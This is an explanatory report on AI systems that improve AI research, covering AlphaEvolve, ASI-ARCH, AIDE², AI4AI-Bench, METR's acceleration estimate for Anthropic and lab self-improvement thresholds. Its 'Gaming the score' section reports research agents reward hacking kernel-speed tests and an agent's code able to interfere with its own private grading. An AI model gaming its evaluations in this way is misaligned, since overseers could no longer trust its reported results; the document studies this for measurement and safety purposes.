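AlphaEvolve applies evolution, the method behind AmoebaNet and AutoML-Zero, to ordinary computer code, but uses language models to write the changes instead of making them at random. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any solution.

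1. The system takes some of the better programs found so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models write new versions. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the fast Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluator runs every new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the programs with their scores, and the best ones seed the next round.

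Language models can combine changes that random mutation would be very unlikely to find together. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve made 15 mutations to a single program, changing its optimiser, initial weights, loss function and range of hyperparameters. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best previous method, which dates from 1969.

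Other teams have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time

AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications in one of Gemini's kernels, which are small routines that a processor runs over and over. This made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

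The second figure is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a kernel takes a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the bottleneck formula given earlier implies

$$\text{saving}=p\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With s = 1.23, the bracketed term is 0.187, so a saving of 0.01 means p is about 0.053. In 100 hours of training, the kernel would take about 5.3 hours before the change and 4.3 after it. Google DeepMind does not give the kernel's share. If "23% faster" instead means the kernel takes 23% less time, the share is 4.3%.

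Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so this is a weak loop in which an AI system helps train its successors. Suppose AlphaEvolve could make the same kernel 23% faster in every round. The savings would be 1% of the original training time, then 0.81%, then 0.66%, and would never total more than 5.3%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts of training to improve. This 1% gain in 2025 would have met a self-improvement threshold that applied whenever an AI system sped up its successor's training.

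Saving people's time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described regular use in chip design and a better rule for managing cached data, found in two days instead of months. It also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. These are Google DeepMind's own examples of success, and the doubling may partly reflect inefficiency in the old code.

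### ASI-ARCH and its 105 architectures

In July 2025 a team led from Shanghai published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The paper presented ASI-ARCH, a group of language-model agents that design neural networks, as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. It is now titled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* and claims 105 state-of-the-art architectures instead of 106.

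The agents looked for better forms of linear attention, a type of attention whose computation grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically. They started from DeltaNet, a human-designed model. One agent proposed a design and wrote the code, another trained and tested it, and a third analysed the results for the next round. They could also consult about 150 notes drawn from roughly 100 research papers.

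| Stage | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | |

The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days. In the final evaluation, its best design averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The best design therefore beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, almost three times Mamba2's margin of 0.34.

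Online commenters soon questioned the claims. They suspected that the winners were lucky, that thousands of rounds had overfitted the tests, and that the best designs for small models might not be the best at large scale. The paper's own figures give these objections some support.

The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that the agents had also used during the search, but by only 0.25 on six new tests. The baseline scores are erratic too. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, and one test of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.47 of those points. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures when models have 1.3 billion weights and are trained on 100 billion tokens of text. ASI-ARCH's final check used models of that size, trained on less than a sixth as much text.

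The comparison also gave the models the same amount of training text rather than the same compute. The five finalists needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time.

The original paper claimed a "scaling law for scientific discovery" because the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. But a search that learned nothing would also produce linear growth. If every proposal had a 6% chance of success, regardless of earlier results, 1,773 proposals would yield about 106 successes at a steady rate. About three-quarters of the designs passed the exploration stage, much as in the DARTS space, where nearly every candidate was good. A useful baseline would be the same language model proposing designs without seeing earlier results.

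Some of the evidence is more favourable. The team turned patterns in the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other kinds of network, each with 340 million weights, which improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. The agents had therefore found something that worked outside DeltaNet, although only one of the gains was large.

### How often agents change the learning algorithm

An agent that is allowed to edit anything can still spend its time adjusting settings. *AI4AI-Bench*, published in August 2026, measures how often this happens. For each of ten tasks, an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a research team's code, using a quick test as a guide. Its final code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the result.

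A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. Above 0.1, the score is

$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{distance from the original to perfection}}$$

| Task | Measure | Original | Best of 29 attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code | problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on a puzzle | puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.00 |
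| Learning from a teacher model | maths problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
| Training a reward model | preferences predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Training on preferences | instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
| Tuning an image generator | aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning chosen facts | combined score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Generating molecules | loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
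| Averaging 72 image models | accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Removing 70% of a model's weights | perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

The 29 attempts came from six language models at different levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191, Kimi K3 0.174, Claude Sonnet 5 0.145, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.135 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.117. These averages look low partly because a perfect score is often impossible. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Still, 124 of the 290 attempts scored below the original algorithm.

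A separate language model classified the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them (54%), the agent changed only run settings, such as the length, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. In the other 122 (46%), it changed how the model learned, through the loss, the source of feedback, the update rule or the data. The narrowest of these categories matter most for algorithm design. One of them, changes to the loss, included 87 submissions (33%).

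Submissions that changed how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, and the rest scored 0.126. The stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not have caused the higher scores. From the lowest level of reasoning effort to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The most successful changes used known techniques. On the puzzle, some agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, worked out the best moves and trained the model to copy them. On the weight-removal task, one agent added a stage of training to a method that had none. This was sensible, but the added training used compute that the original method did not, so the improvement does not come only from a better rule for removing weights. On fine-tuning and learning from a teacher,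 where people had already refined the standard recipes, even the best of 29 attempts gained little more than a percentage point.

### AIDE², an agent that rewrites research agents

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of search to an agent's own code. Their system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, rewrites the harness, the code around a language model that controls what the model sees, which attempts it builds on and which solution it submits. The language model does not change.

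1. An outer agent reads the code and results of earlier versions and rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of research tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each.
3. The system grades its solutions on private data that the rewritten agent never sees.
4. If the grade is a new record, this version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

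The accepted versions also did well on tests not used to select them. Versions 47 and 85 are numbered by the steps that produced them, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Test | Version 0 | Version 47 | Version 85 | Commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
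| Improving research code | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 clearly improved on version 0 in the first three tests. Its lead over the commercial agent was clear only in the programming contests, where the commercial agent was no better than version 0 and so was a weak baseline. The weather test was small, with one task and three runs per agent, but both rewritten versions found nearly the same good solution every time, while the other two agents rarely did.

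Version 0 always builds on its highest-scoring attempt. Version 85 divides its attempts among five styles, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and uses a standard formula from 2002 to balance reusing styles that have worked with trying less-used ones. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than version 0's, so the same budget could allow more attempts.

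### Whether the improved agent improves faster

Throughout the main run, the outer agent was Weco's commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run shows repeated improvement but not recursion, because a fixed agent was improving a simpler one, and none of the seven accepted versions helped produce its successor.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for recursion directly with what they call the ignition test. They used version 47 as the outer agent in three runs and the commercial agent in three others. Every run started from version 47's code and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the outer agent and 0.782 with the commercial agent. Version 47 reached its final level after about 20 steps and the commercial agent after about 40, but the team considers three runs per agent too few to establish a difference.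 With that few runs, a standard test would reliably detect a gap only if it were at least about three times the typical variation between runs.

The similar final grades could also reflect a limit in the tasks. Both averages are close to the 0.778 from the main run, so there may have been little left to gain. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. Near such a limit, the time an agent takes to reach it is more informative than the final grade. Version 47's apparent lead in speed would therefore be worth testing with more runs.

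An ordinary benchmark score cannot replace this test either. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which studies coding agents that edit themselves, found a mismatch between how well an agent performs and how much its later versions improve. It proposes judging an agent by its descendants' scores. A fuller test of recursion would have versions 0, 47 and 85 each rewrite the same agent with the same budget, then compare the resulting gains on new tasks. If each later version produced larger gains, the loop would be recursive.

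Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's July announcement, quotes the company as writing that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

### Gaming the score

Any search that picks the best of many candidates tends to overfit its validation data. If 100 designs are equally good but chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the winner will look about 0.25 points better than it is. Research agents have this problem too, but they can also write code that raises the score without achieving the intended result, which is called reward hacking. A program that only chooses a learning rate has far fewer ways to do this.

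Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task that AIDE² had not used for selection. The agents had to make kernels faster on an isolated speed test, and the researchers then put those kernels into the training code of real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel gained more than 2% in the isolated test but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up. This happened in 21 of 38 cases for version 0, 15 for the commercial agent and 12 for version 85. These counts may include ordinary overfitting to the test conditions as well as deliberate tricks.

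An earlier study by the same company, included in *SpecBench* (2026), found that 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of programming-contest optimisations improved the agent's score without improving performance on the real task. A step called retrospection reduced the rate for kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but did not consistently help in the contests.

Keeping the deciding score private is a better-supported defence. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score, and only the private grade ruled them out. But even a private grade needs protection from the agent's code. In one AIDE² task, a single failed test case crashed the private scoring of all the others until version 85 added a patch. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the flaw rather than exploiting it. Still, the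 patch shows that the agent's code could affect its own grading, and some of the later gain may be points that earlier versions had lost to the bug.

A score that comes from another model is especially easy to game. In the image task of AI4AI-Bench, a fixed model rates how attractive the pictures are, and agents may train directly against that rating. The rise from 5.84 to 17.7 could therefore come partly from pictures that the model overrates. ASI-ARCH has a similar weakness, because a language model's rating of each design makes up a third of the score. After about 900 experiments, the measured parts of the score levelled off while the model's ratings kept rising. The team sees this as a sign of better designs, but the ratings would also rise if the agents were learning what the model rates highly.

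People do much of the work of preventing this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### What is new since AutoML

The optimisers that trained one another in 2021 could change only their weights. AIDE² changed how an agent searches and what it remembers, and the changes carried over to other language models. With a budget of $20 per run in the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash with version 85 of the agent scored 1,858, ahead of the more expensive Claude Fable 5 with version 0, which scored 1,796. In the machine-learning competitions, however, version 85 made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

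Agents can also work on code that nobody prepared as a search space. Their improvements can feed into the systems that run them, as AlphaEvolve's kernel did, whereas a better image classifier could not. Agents are versatile largely because of what their language models have learned from people. When a language model traced the ideas behind ASI-ARCH's designs, it classed about 10% of them as original, and only 7% of those in the 105 best designs. It attributed the rest to the research notes or earlier experiments.

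Variation between runs, an old measurement problem, still makes results hard to compare. ASI-ARCH's team tested whether GPT-5.5 could prepare the research notes instead of people. The best score was 2.550 with GPT-5.5's notes and 2.516 with the human notes. A second run with the human notes scored 2.431, so repeating the same search changed the result more than replacing the notes did.

People also set the research direction. They chose the tasks, budgets and selection rules for AIDE², and Der Spiegel (2026) reports that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve. It adds that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, which would be a more serious limit if agents also chose their own goals.

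## Measurements of AI-driven acceleration inside AI companies

In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and part of the acceleration may have other causes. Anthropic staff estimated that their own productivity had risen about 12-fold, but this does not speed up the company's progress by the same factor.

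### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on access from 12 August to 29 October. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not try out unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but it saw the models' scores and the dates on which most employees gained access to them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research inside a company well before the public knows it exists.

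Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Estimates based on the benchmark figures alone varied.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
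| Overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team) |

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

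METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

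### How the capability index works

The 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines many benchmarks by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's original assumes roughly that

$$\text{benchmark score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable scores 73% and one 40 points more capable scores 98%. Adding another 10 points raises that only to 99%, so a benchmark that models have nearly mastered can hardly tell a large improvement from a small one. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this state. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model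 capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The acceleration is the slope of the index after October 2025 divided by the slope before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on METR's chart, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope was about 15.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, comes largely from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The scale has no natural unit, so an assumption that places the hardest tasks further apart also makes recent models look further apart. The wider range is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval.

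The result also depends on which models are included. With public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and then kept growing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. dprkay found that a combination also matched the chart well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In that case progress did speed up, but extrapolating the 1.9 would treat the one-time jump as if it happened every year.

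### Benchmark tuning and late reasoning training

The estimate falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. By contrast, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own version of the index.

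Another explanation is the introduction of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that these models were improving two to three times as fast as others. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced such training. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's scores did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the leading edge of the field did not reach four times its old rate, so Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

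This explanation doesn't depend on AI researchers, and it is consistent with the lower figure for all developers. METR's benchmark results can't rule it out. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Its reasons for the second judgement are redacted, which is the most important gap in the public evidence.

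The index also covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Even in programming, real work has to meet stricter standards. A short research update listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Doubling the rate of progress on such tests may therefore mean a smaller improvement in the rest of research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises the same doubt but still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

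### Compute growth and the 80% estimate

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If Anthropic's compute had started to grow faster in late 2025, that alone could have steepened the index. Compute growing at its old rate would have contributed as much each year before the change as after it, so it couldn't explain a change in slope. METR had Anthropic's internal data on training compute and was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't repeat the check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models, and leaves open whether Anthropic's compute was above trend.

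METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have multiplied progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

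Experiments need compute as well, and growth in training compute does not capture it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong incentive to expand their experiment compute in proportion. The argument uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute available for research. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

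The split between the contributions of extra compute and AI use is partly a matter of definition, because the extra compute would have been less useful without AI to write and run the extra experiments. But the split affects policy, because if research compute accounts for much of the acceleration, a regulator could slow progress by limiting that compute without restricting how researchers use AI.

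### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the company's overall progress, it must have sped up its researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own acceleration threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

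Cotra estimates a quantity close to what Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls serial labour acceleration. A value of 4 means AI help is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. This is more valuable than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate with one another.

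1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the two growth rates add. If total growth doubles and compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to become 2 + c/a times as fast, where c and a are the earlier growth rates of compute and algorithms. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to compute having contributed between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. To allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3.
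2. Algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, and is proportional to the square root of their product (a Cobb-Douglas model). If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Keeping up the doubled rate therefore takes ever more labour. After several months of it, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up today at about 10.

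The first two steps are easy to rerun with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|
| Cotra's: algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast, equal weights | 4 to 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Experiment compute rises in proportion to labour | 2 to 3 |
| Overall acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2 | 2.6 to 3.2 |

The weight given to labour matters little, but the other two changes lower the estimate to about 3. The square root also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that labour can make up for missing compute to a moderate degree. This value lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour could at most double algorithmic progress, so the first step's 2.5 to 3 would require more experiment compute.

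Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is weak support for the result, because the staff figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In April 2026, Redwood Research judged even a fourfold labour acceleration very unlikely. Either AI became much more useful over the next six months, or at least one assumption behind the higher figures is wrong.

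### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each model was tested on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI reported the loss as log-perplexity, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the text that comes next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

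The ratio is large mainly because the earlier decline was slow. If the loss had fallen by 0.044 per year before 2026, the same recent progress would be a 3.5-fold acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, the company's progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining (including the shift to reasoning models), which this measure leaves out.

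In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't involve automated researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the break in the line coincides with a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used compute it couldn't exploit before. gw argues that this should be the default hypothesis, but doesn't claim it is definitely true. The loss data can't distinguish this explanation from acceleration by AI, because either would produce a steep fall after a flat period.

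The measurement also has technical weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Its models' tokenizer also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the scores. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI's loss also disagrees with capability indices, which show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it does not reflect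 reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A sevenfold change in loss therefore does not mean a sevenfold change in the rate of AI progress.

Public discoveries offer a check that does not depend on companies' internal data. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time. METR found no dramatic acceleration in publicly announced optimisations. Companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, however, which weakens this as evidence against a speed-up inside them.

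### Code counts and self-reported speed-ups

The companies' own figures are larger. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware describes another internal test, in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. However, AI does best on tasks like this one, where a program has a clear score, and faster code may shorten training only slightly. AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%.

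Kwa (2026), at METR, argues that the code count still implies a large gain. Suppose research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else, with a weight of one-third on code. Eight times as much code then yields 8^(1/3), or twice, the output. Under every model considered, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the calculation, which assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, or people merge changes they once would have considered not worth making, the amount of code grows faster than research output.

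Survey estimates of AI-driven acceleration depend on the question asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Presumably, they would not have bothered with some of the extra work before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of all these estimates.

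In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. This shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. AI tools have improved enormously since the trial, so it does not show that they slow developers down today.

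Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In a review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Anthropic also has reasons to prefer particular answers. As Tom's Hardware points out, its productivity figures were unaudited and appeared days after it had filed to go public, when evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. Its chief executive has also cited AI's growing role in research when calling for the industry to slow down. But reporting a doubling could bring stricter safeguards under the company's own rules. The public version of its August risk report put the gain from AI at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate slightly below 2. The company thought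 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

### Comparison with AutoML experiments

AutoML studies measured whether software found a better network or setting for a given task. In its assessment, METR tries to measure how fast a whole company is improving its products and how much of that pace comes from its earlier products, which no AutoML study did. The assessment bears directly on whether more capable AI raises research output, an effect that was close to zero for classical AutoML.

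But the good AutoML studies had controls that these measurements lack. They compared each method with random search, using the same search space and compute. Anthropic compares itself with its own past, when it had fewer staff, less compute and different training methods. NAS-Bench-101 also let researchers run each search 500 times, whereas Anthropic has only one history. A lucky discovery in late 2025 would change the slope of the index, and the confidence interval would not reflect it.

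The tests are not fully independent either. Anthropic's index includes benchmarks that the company uses in development, and OpenAI measured loss on its own code. A more independent test would use tasks that an outside group wrote and kept private. The redactions resemble the missing code and seeds in the 12 architecture-search papers that Li and Talwalkar checked, although here an outside team saw the evidence.

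The most useful missing control is a comparison group working without the AI being tested. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. A company could similarly give its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others, keep experiment compute equal, and compare the efficiency gains each team found. This would take longer than a Slack poll, a month may be too short for large projects, and the trial would miss any benefit that spreads between teams. But it would measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on comparisons with the company's past or on staff's impressions of their own speed.

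## How self-improvement thresholds are worded and applied

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared that it had reached one of its self-improvement thresholds. OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps the company's researchers, and Anthropic's concerns how fast its models improve. Reaching either threshold does not automatically stop development. An ordinary tuning run falls far short of both, though some broader phrases in the same documents would cover it.

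### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply its High standard of security controls.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either a leading or a lagging indicator is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is developing a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

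The lagging indicator would come very late. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would produce three more generations, or about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could confirm the speed-up and begin the halt.

The leading indicator may not come much earlier, since an agent that only matched OpenAI's best scientists would not meet it. OpenAI also does not define "superhuman", which matters because automated tuning programs outperformed specialists at single research tasks long before research agents existed. A company could also reach either full automation or a fivefold speed-up without the other.

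OpenAI's High level is its answer to the criticism that thresholds come too late. OpenAI treats reaching that level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and expects to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will need. But it has no level between High, which is like giving every researcher a good assistant, and Critical, which is full automation.

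### The GPT-6.2 verdict

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The company determined that Astra meets the High level for self-improvement and Sol does not, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at that level, though an internal model may have reached it earlier. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging", but did not expect its extra monitoring to be enough when it mattered most.

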